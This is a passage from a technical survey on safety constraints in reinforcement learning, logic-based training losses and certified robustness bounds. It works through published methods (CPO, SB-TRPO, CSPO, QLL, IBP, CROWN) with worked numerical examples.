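Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, bound the reward that the conservative surrogate loses. Let R be the best reward under the chance constraint and R′ the best under the limit E[N] ≤ δ, in episodes of H steps. If the policy class is rich enough to represent any policy, then

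R′ ≤ R ≤ R′ + λδ(H − 1)/H.

Under the chance constraint, at most a share δ of all steps can be unsafe, which happens when a share δ of episodes are unsafe from beginning to end. The surrogate allows a share of only δ/H. The bound multiplies the difference between these shares by λ, the multiplier of the surrogate problem, which is the rate at which reward would rise if the designer loosened the surrogate's limit. A small δ does not by itself make the loss small, because λ may grow as δ shrinks. In one navigation task, the bound tightened as the required safety rose, but it showed no such trend in another, where the policy had a cruder form.

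The same paper derives a gradient for the chance constraint itself. This gradient multiplies the usual policy-gradient term, which gives the direction that makes the chosen actions more likely, by 1 if the whole episode was safe and 0 otherwise. A second version reduces noise by learning to predict the probability that the rest of the episode will be safe.

Chen and colleagues tested expected-cost and chance constraints on a simulated lunar lander that had to stay below a speed limit throughout the descent in 95% of episodes. The share of episodes that complied was 84.3% without a constraint, 89.0% with an expected-cost constraint, 93.3% with the basic chance-constraint gradient, and 95.3% with the less noisy version of that gradient. The expected-cost and basic chance-constraint methods earned similar rewards.

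The surrogate is supposed to be conservative, but its guarantee applies only to policies that satisfy it, and this training run did not return one. The policy followed the rule in 89.0% of episodes and broke it in the other 11%, so its E[N] was at least 0.11, above the limit of 0.05. With 1,000 steps per episode, that limit requires 99.995% of steps to be safe on average, which is hard to measure from a modest number of episodes and even harder to enforce.

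In a simulated driving task, 99% of episodes were safe with the chance-constraint method, against 89% with the expected-cost method. The chance-constraint method also had nearly twice the reward. The two methods used different learning algorithms in this task, so the constraint may not account for all of the difference.

### The conversion on real robots

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that the exact chance constraint tended to stall training for a humanoid robot and a small drone, possibly because the signal was too sparse. They trained with the conservative conversion instead, in which each unsafe step costs 1 − δ/H and each safe step costs −δ/H. The expected total is then at most zero exactly when E[N], the expected number of unsafe steps, is at most δ. In practice they also raised the cost of safe states near the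 boundary, which gives the algorithm a cost to reduce before a violation occurs.

They discounted future costs as well, and this weakens the guarantee. With a discount factor γ, satisfying the constraint ensures only that the probability of a violation is at most δκ, where

κ = (1 + γ⁻¹ + γ⁻² + … + γ^−(H−1)) / H.

The humanoid's episodes had 500 steps, with γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.1. That makes κ about 30 and the guaranteed maximum probability about 3, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. For the drone, with 1,000 steps and δ = 0.05, the guaranteed maximum is about 115. The paper's correction is to divide δ by κ, but for the humanoid this would make an already conservative limit about 30 times stricter.

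The algorithm builds on proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method that improves a policy in small steps. If a PPO step would violate a local version of the constraint, the algorithm replaces it with the closest direction that does not.

In simulation, the humanoid learned to walk with far fewer violations than under plain PPO and reached a comparable final reward. It also learned to squat and crawl within height limits that plain PPO broke. On squatting, the new method was safer than PPO with an adaptive multiplier and earned similar reward. PPO with a fixed penalty did about as well with the right weight, but that weight varied a lot between tasks. The trained policies also worked on the physical robots, and the drone avoided moving obstacles.

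Mestres and colleagues measured how often the rule was broken, as the share of episodes with at least one violation. The evidence for safety comes from this measurement rather than from the theory, which requires more episodes per update and smaller steps than the experiments used. They say the theory's guarantees are loose compared with the safety they observed. One reason may be that they estimated costs from segments of 24 or 32 steps, over which a discount factor of 0.99 changes little.

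### The mean of the worst cases

CVaR offers a less wasteful conservative surrogate for a chance constraint, provided the designer measures the right quantity. Its formula is

CVaR_δ(C) = min over t of { t + E[max(0, C − t)] / δ }.

The best t is the cost that only the worst δ of episodes exceed, and the second term adds their average excess over it.

The formula comes from a hinge with an adjustable slope, max(0, C − t)/(d − t) for any t below d. As with the earlier hinge, keeping its mean at or below δ guarantees the chance constraint. Rearranging this condition gives t + E[max(0, C − t)]/δ ≤ d. The CVaR constraint uses the t that minimizes the left side.

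Limiting CVaR instead of average cost gains nothing when the cost is N, the number of unsafe steps in an episode. If at most a share δ of episodes contain an unsafe step, the worst δ of episodes include every unsafe step, so CVaR_δ(N) = E[N]/δ. Limiting CVaR_δ(N) to 1 is then the same as limiting E[N] to δ.

The advantage appears when the score also records how safe the safe episodes were. Let Z be the furthest that a robot intrudes into a forbidden zone during an episode, with a negative value if it stays outside. Suppose a policy intrudes by 0.1 metres in 4% of episodes and keeps at least 0.5 metres away in the rest. Its worst 5% of episodes average

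(0.04 × 0.1 − 0.01 × 0.5) / 0.05 = −0.02 metres,

so it passes a CVaR limit of zero, however many steps each intrusion lasts. If the robot kept only 0.2 metres away in the safe episodes, the average would be +0.04 and the policy would fail, although it would still violate the rule in only 4% of episodes.

Convexity, the usual argument for CVaR, is a weaker argument in reinforcement learning than it sounds. CVaR is convex when a decision changes the cost of each possible scenario but not its probability, whereas a policy changes the probabilities. With δ = 50% and a limit of 5, a policy that always costs 5 is acceptable, and so is one that costs 10 in a quarter of episodes and nothing in the rest. If the agent tosses a coin before each episode to choose between them, the worst half of its episodes average 6.25, which is above the limit. Mixing two acceptable policies can't break a limit on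 expected cost, because the mean of a mixture lies between the means of its parts.

For any fixed t, the expression is still an expectation, so an algorithm can alternate between adjusting t and adjusting the policy, using the same kind of gradients as before. Montenegro and colleagues extend their policy-gradient algorithms to CVaR and other risk measures.

### The estimate inside the algorithm

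A designer who is content with a limit on expected cost still has to enforce it on policies that have not yet run. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), a widely used algorithm from 2017, does this with a local estimate. It has data from the current policy π and must predict the cost of a slightly different policy π′. The exact change in expected discounted cost is

J(π′) − J(π) = (1/(1 − γ)) · Σ d_π′(s) · A(s).

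A(s) is the expected extra cost if the agent takes one action from the new policy π′ in state s and then follows the old policy π. The weight d_π′(s) is the discounted share of time that π′ spends in s. The algorithm only has data from states that π visits, so it uses d_π instead. It restricts the search to a trust region, the set of policies whose average KL divergence from π is at most a small D, so that the two policies visit similar states.

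We can bound the error this introduces. Let ε be the largest size of A(s) in any state. Swapping the weights changes the sum by at most ε times the total difference between d_π′ and d_π. That difference is at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the average distance between the two policies' action probabilities, and Pinsker's inequality limits the average distance to √(D/2). Together these give a maximum overshoot of

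√(2D) · γε / (1 − γ)².

With D = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is about 1,400ε, though ε is small when the two policies are close. If the divergence is at most 0.01 in every state, and the best and worst actions in a state never differ by more than one unit of future cost, then ε is at most 0.07 and the bound is about 99. But if a step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost cannot exceed 100, so the bound excludes almost nothing.

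Actual overshoots are much smaller. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) reports tests with a limit of 25 on the mean cost per episode, in which CPO finished at 26.9 on one navigation task and 33.3 on another. The trust region evidently helps, but a designer cannot use the theorem to decide how much margin to leave.

### When the limit is zero

A limit of zero on expected cost is equivalent to an outright ban, but it creates a different problem. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) traces this problem to CPO's recovery phase. When no policy in the trust region satisfies the limit, CPO reduces cost as fast as possible and ignores reward.

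In one constructed example, recovery keeps CPO from reaching the ideal policy. At the start, action a takes the agent to a second state, where action b earns the only reward and action a incurs a cost. The ideal policy enters the second state and chooses b. During recovery, however, entering the second state more often would raise the expected cost as long as the policy still sometimes chooses a there, so CPO never increases the probability of entering. If the initial policy enters 20% of the time, CPO can never earn more than 20% of the available reward.

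In methods with an adaptive multiplier, the multiplier can rise but never fall because measured cost can't go below zero. The result therefore depends heavily on the multiplier's starting value.

At each update, SB-TRPO works out the largest cost reduction available within the trust region and requires only a fraction β of it (0.75 in the main experiments). The rest of the allowed change can go towards reward. In practice, it computes one step that is best for reward and one that is best for safety, then mixes them. With β = 0.75, if the reward step would raise the cost by 2 and the safety step would lower it by 4, the mixture has to lower it by 3, which gives the safety step a weight of 5/6. Wagner and colleagues prove that the idealized version reaches the lowest possible cost, and the best reward compatible with it, when there are finitely many states and actions and each update is solved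 exactly.

The experiments used seven tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a benchmark of simulated robots, with every method's cost limit set to zero. The table shows four of the tasks. Each cell gives the share of episodes without a violation, followed by the mean reward, with the reward counted as zero for any episode that had a violation.

| Task | SB-TRPO | CPO | PPO with multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
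| Car Circle | 99%; 7.5 | 99%; 0.96 | 86%; 7.5 |
| Point Goal | 68%; 1.6 | 86%; −1.3 | 47%; 1.3 |
| Car Goal | 66%; 1.4 | 82%; −0.73 | 45%; 1.2 |
| Hopper Velocity | 100%; 860 | 100%; 880 | 58%; 510 |

On Car Circle, SB-TRPO is as safe as CPO and far more useful. On the two Goal tasks, it trades safety for reward, and about a third of its episodes contain a violation, even though the limit it trained under was equivalent to a ban. Wagner and colleagues attribute part of this gap to sparse cost signals and noisy gradients, which affect all the methods, and recommend adding safeguards at deployment.

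SB-TRPO's violations on Point Goal were concentrated in a minority of episodes. Its mean cost was 18 per episode, but only 32% of episodes had any violation, so the mean cost of those episodes was about 56. Researchers commonly limit mean cost in this benchmark to 25. If a policy's violating episodes had the same mean cost of 56, it could meet that limit while violating the rule in 44% of its episodes.

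### Keeping the average closer to its limit

Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization (CSPO) uses a positive cost limit and aims to enforce it more steadily. Adaptive multipliers can oscillate because they adjust late. By the time the policy meets the limit, the multiplier may be large enough to make the policy overcautious. Belouadah and colleagues add a correction that applies only while the policy violates the limit and depends on how sensitive the cost is to the policy's parameters.

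If the mean cost exceeds the limit by g and its gradient has length G, the shortest step back to the limit is about g/G long. For an excess of 5, the step is about 0.5 where the cost is steep (G = 10) and 10 where it is nearly flat (G = 0.5). CSPO is designed to cover a chosen fraction α of that distance. In effect, it increases the multiplier from λ to λ + αg/G². The extra term vanishes once the policy meets the limit, so the constrained problem keeps the same candidate solutions.

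On each of nine Safety Gymnasium tasks, CSPO's final mean cost was below the limit of 25, ranging from 4.8 to 24.5. On Point Goal, its reward was 23.8 at a cost of 23.7, compared with 21.8 at a cost of 22.0 for PPO with an ordinary multiplier. CSPO did not always get the highest reward among methods that met the limit. On HalfCheetah, a running task, another such method got 2,871, compared with CSPO's 2,008.

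Belouadah and colleagues also measured how often each method broke the limit during training and how quickly it recovered. CSPO rarely broke it and usually recovered fast, though it took longer where the cost was steep (about six epochs, or rounds of training, against two on the Humanoid task). Both measures use the average over an epoch, so if 40% of the episodes cost 60 each and the others cost nothing, the mean is 24 and the epoch counts as safe.

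## Can a logical requirement be turned into a training loss without changing its meaning?

An average-cost limit depends only on whether each step was unsafe, but many requirements combine several conditions. A drone may have to stay under a ceiling and pass a mast on one side or the other, and an image classifier may have to give the same answer for every small change to a picture. A differentiable logic turns the formula for such a requirement into a surrogate by replacing each "and", "or" and "for all" with an arithmetic operation, so that training can improve the result by gradient descent. The translation always changes something. Some operations produce a result whose sign no longer shows whether the formula holds, while others give no gradient to most of the formula's conditions.

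### One formula in three translations

Suppose a drone must stay below 10 metres and pass a mast with at least half a metre to spare, on the left or on the right. The formula is A and (L or R), where A is the altitude condition and L and R are the conditions for passing on the left and on the right. Each condition's score is the number of metres by which the drone meets it, negative if the drone falls short. The training loss is minus the score of the whole formula.

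Drone 1 flies at 9.7 metres and passes 0.7 metres to the right of the mast. Its scores for A, L and R are 0.3, −1.2 and 0.2, so it complies. Drone 2 flies at 7 metres, straight at the mast, and its scores are 3, −0.5 and −0.5.

The simplest translation uses the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or". Drone 1 gets min(0.3, max(−1.2, 0.2)) = 0.2, and drone 2 gets −0.5. The sign is right in both cases, as it always is with this translation.

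Product logic, one of the fuzzy logics, uses degrees of truth between 0 and 1. It replaces "x and y" with xy and "x or y" with x + y − xy, the same formulas that give the probabilities of independent events. A sigmoid can convert metres into degrees of truth, which gives drone 1 the values 0.57, 0.23 and 0.55. The "or" of the last two is 0.65, and multiplying it by the first gives 0.38 for the whole formula, calculated from unrounded values.

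The third translation replaces the maximum with log-sum-exp, a smooth function with a sharpness p:

smax(a₁, …, aₙ) = (1/p) · log(e^(p·a₁) + … + e^(p·aₙ)).

The smooth minimum is smin(a₁, …, aₙ) = −smax(−a₁, …, −aₙ).

| Translation | Drone 1 (complies) | Drone 2 (hits the mast) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum and maximum | 0.20 | −0.50 |
| Product | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Log-sum-exp, p = 1 | −0.33 | 0.13 |
| Log-sum-exp, p = 10 | 0.17 | −0.43 |

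The product scores the drone that hits the mast above the one that complies, because it combines two failed options, each true to degree 0.38, into an "or" that is true to degree 0.61. A sigmoid ten times as steep would correct the ranking, giving 0.84 for the drone that complies and 0.01 for the one that hits the mast. Long formulas have the opposite problem, since a hundred conditions that are each true to degree 0.99 give an "and" of only 0.37. Log-sum-exp gets the sign wrong for both drones with p = 1 but right for both with p = 10.

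The minimum and maximum always give the correct sign, but they work poorly for training. Drone 1's score depends only on R, so a small change in altitude has no effect on it, even though the altitude margin A is only 10 centimetres larger. With a hundred conditions, each training step would respond only to the worst one. Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, call this the shadowing problem. Log-sum-exp with p = 10 splits Drone 1's gradient, giving 73% to R and 27% to A.

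A "for all" requirement over a finite list, such as a hundred time steps, can be written as one condition per item, joined by "and". A continuous region, such as every image within a certain distance of a photograph, cannot be listed this way, so training usually relies on an attack, which starts from the photograph and repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that raises the loss. Training then uses the loss at the worst image found in place of the loss over the whole region, but the attack may miss a worse image.

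### Which way the errors point

A sum of n exponentials is at least as large as its largest term and at most n times as large. Log-sum-exp therefore exceeds the true maximum by at most (log n)/p, and it reaches that bound when all the terms are equal. For 100 terms and p = 10, the bound is 0.46. If a drone must respect a limit at each of 100 time steps and stays a steady 0.4 metres inside it, the smooth minimum is 0.4 − 0.46 = −0.06, which counts as a violation.

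Raising p to 100 cuts the bound to 0.046 but brings the shadowing back. A condition whose score is 0.1 above the lowest gets 37% as much gradient as the lowest when p = 10, and about 0.0045% as much when p = 100.

Smoothing an "and" is conservative because the smooth minimum is never above the true minimum, while smoothing an "or" is permissive because the smooth maximum is never below the true maximum. This permissiveness let drone 2 pass at p = 1, where its two failed options, at −0.5 each, combined into −0.5 + log 2 ≈ +0.19.

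This problem arises in signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL for stating requirements on real-valued signals with time limits, such as "reach the dock within 10 seconds and stay 1 metre from the wall throughout". The standard STL score is calculated using minimums and maximums. Finding the trajectory with the best score is a mixed-integer problem, and the solving time can grow exponentially with the number of conditions and time steps. Smoothing the score with log-sum-exp allows gradient methods, but a positive score no longer guarantees that the trajectory satisfies the formula.

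Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin (2020), in *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control*, restore the guarantee by changing only the maximum. They keep the log-sum-exp minimum and replace the maximum with a weighted average,

(a₁·e^(k·a₁) + … + aₙ·e^(k·aₙ)) / (e^(k·a₁) + … + e^(k·aₙ)).

An average cannot exceed its largest term, so the smooth maximum, like the smooth minimum, never exceeds the true value. The designer must first rewrite the formula so that "not" applies only to single conditions, because negating an underestimate gives an overestimate. Then the smooth score of the whole formula never exceeds the true score, so the surrogate is sound, meaning that a positive smooth score proves the trajectory complies.

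With both sharpness settings at 1, drone 2 now gets −0.53, so the surrogate correctly rejects it. But drone 1, which is compliant, gets −0.60, so the surrogate rejects it too, and by a larger margin than before. The weighted average also has a negative gradient for any option scoring more than 1/k below the average, so improving a poor option can lower the trajectory's score.

Welikala, Lin and Antsaklis (2023), in *Smooth Robustness Measures for Symbolic Control Via Signal Temporal Logic*, analyze the other combinations. A weighted-average minimum with a log-sum-exp maximum never underestimates the true score, so a negative result proves a violation, which is useful to an engineer searching for failures. If both operations use the same kind of smoothing, the sign of the score proves neither satisfaction nor violation. They also show how to derive error bounds for a whole formula, so the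 designer can choose the sharpness based on the error they will accept.

### What no "and" can do

Varnai and Dimarogonas studied which properties a logical "and" should have when a learning algorithm uses it, and found that three desirable ones cannot all hold at once.

An operation is idempotent if combining a score with itself returns the same score. Without this property, a designer who states a requirement twice gives it extra weight in training. An operation is associative if the way scores are grouped doesn't affect the result. A program can then build a long "and" out of pairs, and a designer can regroup the parts of a formula without changing the loss. The remaining property, called shadow-lifting, means that when all the scores are equal, raising any one of them raises the result, so training rewards partial progress.

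The scores 1, 1, 1.03 and the scores 1, 1.03, 1.03 show the conflict. If the operation is associative and idempotent, the two 1s in the first list merge into one, as do the two 1.03s in the second. Both lists reduce to "1 and 1.03", so they must give the same result. But the first list improves on 1, 1, 1 in one place and the second improves on it in two, so a responsive operation has to rank the second higher. If the operation is also smooth at 1, 1, 1 and treats its inputs alike, the results should be about 1.01 and 1.02.

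Each differentiable logic therefore lacks at least one of the three properties. DL2, which Fischer and colleagues introduced in 2019, adds losses. Quantitative linear logic (QLL), from 2026, uses log-sum-exp.

| Logic | "And" | Idempotent | Associative | Responsive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel logic, standard STL | Minimum | Yes | Yes | No |
| Łukasiewicz logic | max(x + y − 1, 0) | No | Yes | No |
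| Product logic | xy | No | Yes | Yes |
| DL2 | Sum of losses | No | Yes | Yes |
| Varnai and Dimarogonas's STL score | Exponentially weighted average | Yes | No | Yes |
| QLL | Log-sum-exp | No | Yes | Yes |

*A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) compares these logics, except QLL, in Rocq, a program that checks proofs, and corrects some errors in earlier work. None of the logics has every property considered. Łukasiewicz logic differs from ordinary logic even in which statements are true, because its "or" is min(x + y, 1), so joining two half-true statements with "or" gives a completely true one.

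Stating a requirement twice doubles its loss in DL2 but lowers its score by only (log 2)/p in QLL, or 0.07 at p = 10. Losing idempotence seems less harmful than losing the other properties because a designer can avoid writing a requirement twice, but near-duplicates are harder to avoid. A drone that hovers for 100 time steps meets practically the same condition 100 times, which caused the error of 0.46.

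Varnai and Dimarogonas gave up associativity instead. Their operation always has the correct sign, but it has a kink where both scores are zero. They prove that no idempotent "and" with the correct sign can be smooth everywhere. If one score is 0 and the other is positive, the sign rule and continuity force the result to be 0, so raising either score alone from (0, 0) doesn't change the result. If the operation were smooth there, its slope would also be zero when both scores rise together, but idempotence requires the result to rise exactly as fast as they do.

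Improving one condition can also lower the combined score. With the setting from the paper's experiments, scores of −1 and −0.6 combine to −0.92. If the second score rises to +1, meaning the system now satisfies that condition, the combined score falls to −1.00.

The operation was tested on a simulated robot that had to keep visiting two nearby regions, with 25 runs for each setting. When learning succeeded, the robot satisfied the task after 20–25% fewer iterations than with the ordinary minimum. But without an initial hint about the route, only 60% of runs with the operation reached a feasible solution, compared with 84% with the minimum. The operation's partial credit sped up learning but sometimes rewarded progress towards a route that the robot was too slow to complete.

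### What a small loss means

DL2 turns "a ≤ b" into max(a − b, 0), "and" into a sum, and "or" into a product. By its main theorem, the loss is zero exactly when the formula holds. Drone 1 has a loss of 0 and drone 2 has a loss of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so DL2 correctly classifies drone 1 as satisfying the formula and drone 2 as violating it.

Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026), in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, object that this theorem covers only one value of the loss, which training practically never reaches. The logical loss is an average over thousands of examples, and it competes with the loss for wrong predictions. If it settles at 0.01, the theorem can't be used to tell what has gone wrong, because a single condition missed by 0.01 gives that loss, and so does an "or" with both options missed by 0.1. The theorem also gives no reason to expect that lowering the loss from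 0.02 to 0.01 brings the system closer to compliance.

Their alternative is to make proof itself a matter of degree. In QLL, each rule of inference comes with an operation that combines the values of its premises, so every proof has a value between zero and infinity. A formula's provability is the highest value that its proofs can reach, or approach. They then prove that, for a network's outputs at a given input,

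provability = e^(−loss).

A loss of 0.1 corresponds to a provability of 0.90, and a loss of 0.2 to 0.82. This correspondence holds at every sharpness p. Every value of the loss has a logical meaning, and lowering the loss always raises the provability.

However, the meaning in question is QLL's own. Infinite sharpness restores the minimum and maximum, and a formula then has a provability of at least 1 exactly when it is true in the ordinary sense. At finite sharpness, the two can differ. For example, drone 2 hits the mast but scores 0.13 at p = 1, which is a loss of −0.13 and a provability of 1.14. QLL uses log-sum-exp for both "and" and "or", and in STL this combination guarantees nothing about the sign. A formula with no "or" is safer because all the errors are conservative.

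Capucci and colleagues do not regard this as a defect. They argue that verification of learned systems should itself become quantitative, because a yes-or-no test can give opposite verdicts on two almost identical networks on either side of a threshold. This is a good argument when someone chose the threshold for convenience, as with most limits on how much an image may change. It is weaker when the threshold is a physical boundary, such as the surface of a mast.

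A designer can get a yes-or-no guarantee at a single input by requiring the score to exceed a margin. The drone formula has one "or" with two options, so its score is too high by at most (log 2)/p. At p = 10, a score above 0.07 therefore guarantees compliance at that input.

Like the guarantee, the provability theorem does not extend to a region of inputs. It covers only propositional formulas, which combine finitely many conditions with "and", "or" and "not". For example, "The correct class scores at least as high as each of the ten classes" is propositional because it joins ten comparisons with "and", but "For every image within this distance" is not, because there are infinitely many such images. Capucci and colleagues leave "for all" statements to future work, so for now the attack has to handle that part of the requirement. This is a large gap, since "for all" is usually what makes a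 requirement a safety requirement.

### A test with a verifier

*Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues, 2026) used a verifier to test whether the QLL loss helps in practice. In the main experiment, networks learned to read handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The requirement was that the correct class keep the highest score when every pixel may change by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

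At each training step, an attack searched for the permitted change with the highest logical loss, and training reduced that loss together with the ordinary prediction loss. Flinkow and colleagues scaled the logical loss so that its gradient was always half as large as that of the prediction loss, so no logic could do better just because it produced larger values. They used the same training settings for every logic and trained five networks with each, starting from different random seeds.

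The table gives two measurements as average percentages. The first is the share of test images on which an attack found no violation. The second is certified robustness, the share of images in a random subset of the test set for which the verifier Marabou proved within 30 seconds per image that no violation existed. For certified robustness, the table also gives standard deviations over the five networks.

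| Training loss | Accuracy | No violation found, own loss | No violation found, QLL loss | Certified robustness | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No logic | 97.6 | – | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Product | 97.6 | 94.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| DL2 | 97.1 | 70.4 | 23.1 | 10.4 ± 21.6 | 26.4 |
| QLL (p = 5) | 96.1 | 67.7 | 67.8 | 46.0 ± 23.2 | 30.0 |

The networks trained with the other fuzzy logics and with the STL score also had a certified robustness of 0%.

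The product row shows that attack-based tests can overstate a network's robustness. The attack failed on 94.3% of images when it used the product loss, but on only 0.3% when it used the QLL loss on the same network. The product loss gave the attack too little gradient to find violations that were there. This weakness would also have affected training, which relied on the same attack for its bad examples.

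Timeouts don't explain QLL's lead over DL2. The true share of robust images lies between the share that Marabou could certify and the share on which the stronger attack failed. That range is roughly 46% to 68% for QLL and 10% to 23% for DL2, ignoring the difference between the subset and the full test set.

The spread between seeds is a more serious concern. DL2's five results have a mean of 10.4% and a standard deviation of 21.6%. Because none can be negative, one must be about 46% or more and the other four must average less than 2%. One DL2 network was therefore about as robust as the average QLL network, and the rest were hardly robust at all. The difference between the two means is about 2.5 standard errors, which is fair evidence that QLL does better on average but weak evidence about how much better. With half the permitted change per pixel, QLL's certified robustness was steadier,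 at 88.2 ± 2.7%, while DL2's was 38.6 ± 40.9%.

It is also unclear how much of the advantage comes from logic. Flinkow and colleagues compare the correct class c with all ten classes, including itself. If yᵢ is the network's score for class i, their QLL loss is

(1/p) · log Σᵢ e^(p(yᵢ − y_c)).

At p = 1, the QLL loss is exactly cross-entropy, the standard loss for training classifiers, and at p = 5 it is a sharper version. Minimizing cross-entropy on the worst images that an attack can find is ordinary adversarial training, which was common years before QLL. Recovering a loss that already works fits QLL's design principle of building the logic from operations that machine learning already uses. But the only baseline used neither a logical loss nor adversarial training, so the experiment cannot show whether QLL improves on adversarial training for this requirement.

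Another of their tests separated the effect of the connectives from the effect of the loss's range. It required only that the correct class score above a fixed threshold, so the formula had no "and" or "or" for the logics to translate differently. QLL and the STL score were then the same loss, and both reached 93.4%, while DL2 reached 24.2%. DL2's loss stays at zero once the network complies, so neither the attack nor the training gets any signal from an image that barely passes. The other two losses keep falling as the margin grows. This difference can explain part of DL2's deficit on the main task, but not the failure of the STL score, which has the same range as QLL.

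QLL's advantage is clearest on requirements that combine "for all" with a plain "and". One requirement for Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, was that small changes to a picture should never make a shoe look more like a garment than like its own class, or the reverse. QLL reached 97.4% at p = 1 and 88.0% at p = 10, against 31.0% for DL2. The p = 1 version did best even though it is furthest from the formula's literal meaning, but the spreads overlap. With five comparisons, log-sum-exp at p = 1 can overstate the loss by up to log 5 ≈ 1.6, which may have acted as a safety margin.

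The logics that allow a margin performed similarly on photographs of dice, where a prediction must never include two opposite faces. The STL score led 73.5% to 69.7% when both sharpness parameters were 5, but the best settings of each logic scored within one percentage point of each other. The test set had only 68 photographs, so each one accounted for about 1.5 percentage points.

All these networks were tiny, with two convolutional layers of 4 and 8 channels followed by one hidden layer. Flinkow and colleagues kept them small so that Marabou could finish verifying them, but verification still took almost nine days of computing, more than twice as long as training. They describe the experiments as purely demonstrative. With larger networks, Marabou would leave more images undecided after 30 seconds, unless training also used the kind of bounds that verifiers compute.

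## Why can a more accurate robustness bound train a less robust network?

An attack can miss altered images that fool the network, so certified training instead uses the kind of bound a verifier computes, which covers every permitted change to an image at once. In practice, one of the crudest bounds usually trains the most robust network, because gradient descent can optimize it more easily. More accurate bounds jump or bend sharply as the weights change.

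### The specification and its bound

The specification is local robustness, the requirement that Flinkow and colleagues tested on handwritten digits: the correct class y of an image x₀ must keep the highest score when every pixel may change by up to ε. Researchers call the set of permitted images a norm ball, although with this way of measuring distance it is a box. If fᵢ is the network's score for class i, the smallest lead of the correct class over class i is

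mᵢ = min over x′ in the ball of [ f_y(x′) − fᵢ(x′) ],

and the network is robust at x₀ exactly when every mᵢ is positive.

Computing mᵢ exactly is NP-hard, so certified training uses a lower bound bᵢ ≤ mᵢ that is cheap to compute. The loss is ordinary cross-entropy with the bounds in place of the leads:

log(1 + Σ e^(−bᵢ)), summed over the wrong classes.

If this loss is below log 2 (about 0.69), every e^(−bᵢ) is below 1, so every bᵢ is positive and the network is provably robust at that image. The surrogate is therefore conservative, whereas the loss on the worst image an attack finds can only equal or understate the true worst-case loss.

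### Intervals and lines

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a lower and an upper limit for every unit in the network, layer by layer. To find the upper limit of a weighted sum, it uses the upper limit of each input with a positive weight and the lower limit of each input with a negative one. For a rectified linear unit, it applies the rectifier function to both limits. This takes little more computation than running the network twice.

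IBP treats the numbers it combines as independent, even when they are related. If x lies in [−1, 1], then x − x is always 0, but IBP returns [−1 − 1, 1 + 1] = [−2, 2].

*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) shows the same effect in a tiny network. The input x lies between −1 and 1, and two hidden units each compute max(0, x + w), where w is the only trainable parameter. The first output is one hidden unit plus 1. The second output is the difference between the two hidden units, so it is always 0. With w = 1, each hidden unit lies between 0 and 2, and IBP gives [−2, 2] for the second output.

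CROWN, which is mathematically identical to a method called DeepPoly, avoids much of this error by bounding each unit below and above with linear functions of the previous layer. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) describes how the method then works backwards from an output. To find a lower limit, it replaces each unit in the expression for the output with its lower function if the unit's coefficient is positive and its upper function if the coefficient is negative. It repeats this until only the network's inputs remain, then inserts their limits. Terms from the same input can cancel along the way, so x − x correctly gives 0.

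The lines are exact except at rectified linear units whose input v may be positive or negative. If v lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the upper line runs from 0 at v = l to u at v = u. The lower line is v if u is larger than |l| and 0 otherwise, because that choice leaves less area between the lines.

In the tiny network with w = 0.5, v lies between −0.5 and 1.5, so the lines are v and 0.75v + 0.375. The second output is at most (0.75v + 0.375) − v, which has its maximum of 0.5 at v = −0.5. CROWN returns [−0.5, 0.5], while IBP returns [−1.5, 1.5].

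IBP can still give a tighter bound than CROWN for some outputs. The first output is never below 1, and IBP gives exactly this bound. CROWN's lower line allows the hidden unit to be as low as −0.5, so its bound is only 0.5. CROWN is much tighter than IBP on typical networks, but no theorem guarantees that it always is.

### The paradox on MNIST

Jovanović and colleagues measured the tightness of each type of bound on an MNIST digit classifier that had no robustness training. They plotted the share of images each bound could certify at each ε and took the area under the curve. A tighter bound certifies images at larger ε, so its area is larger.

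They then used each bound to train a small convolutional network from scratch, and recorded the share of test images they could certify with the same bound at ε = 0.3, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. They repeated the training with a fully connected network.

| Bound | Tightness | Certified, convolutional | Certified, fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | 74.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | 57.0% |
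| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% | 70.5% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | 64.2% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | 57.3% |

hBox uses intervals only for rectified linear units whose sign is undecided and exact expressions everywhere else. CROWN-IBP (R) uses IBP for the intermediate layers and CROWN for the output. DeepZ, which is equivalent to Wong and Kolter's relaxation, resembles CROWN but makes the lower line parallel to the upper one.

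IBP had the highest certified robustness in five of the six combinations of dataset and architecture tested. The exception was a fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST, where CROWN-IBP (R) reached 41.1% and IBP reached 40.4%.

These percentages depend on the verifier as well as the network. An exact verifier might have certified more images for the CROWN-trained network, so the experiment shows that that network's robustness is harder to prove but only suggests that it is lower.

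If one bound is provably tighter than another on every network, the best certified robustness that any weights can achieve under it is at least as high as the best under the looser bound. This is because the tighter bound certifies every image that the looser one does, so the weights that are best for the looser bound score at least as well under the tighter one. A lower achievable maximum therefore cannot explain why training with the tighter bound gives a less robust network.

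With a perfect optimizer, then, training with the tighter bound would do at least as well as training with the looser one. The theorem applies to hBox and IBP, because hBox is provably tighter, but not to CROWN and IBP, because neither is always tighter than the other. hBox would certify at least 86.8% of images on the convolutional network trained with IBP, so weights that good exist, but training with hBox failed to find them and reached only 83.7%.

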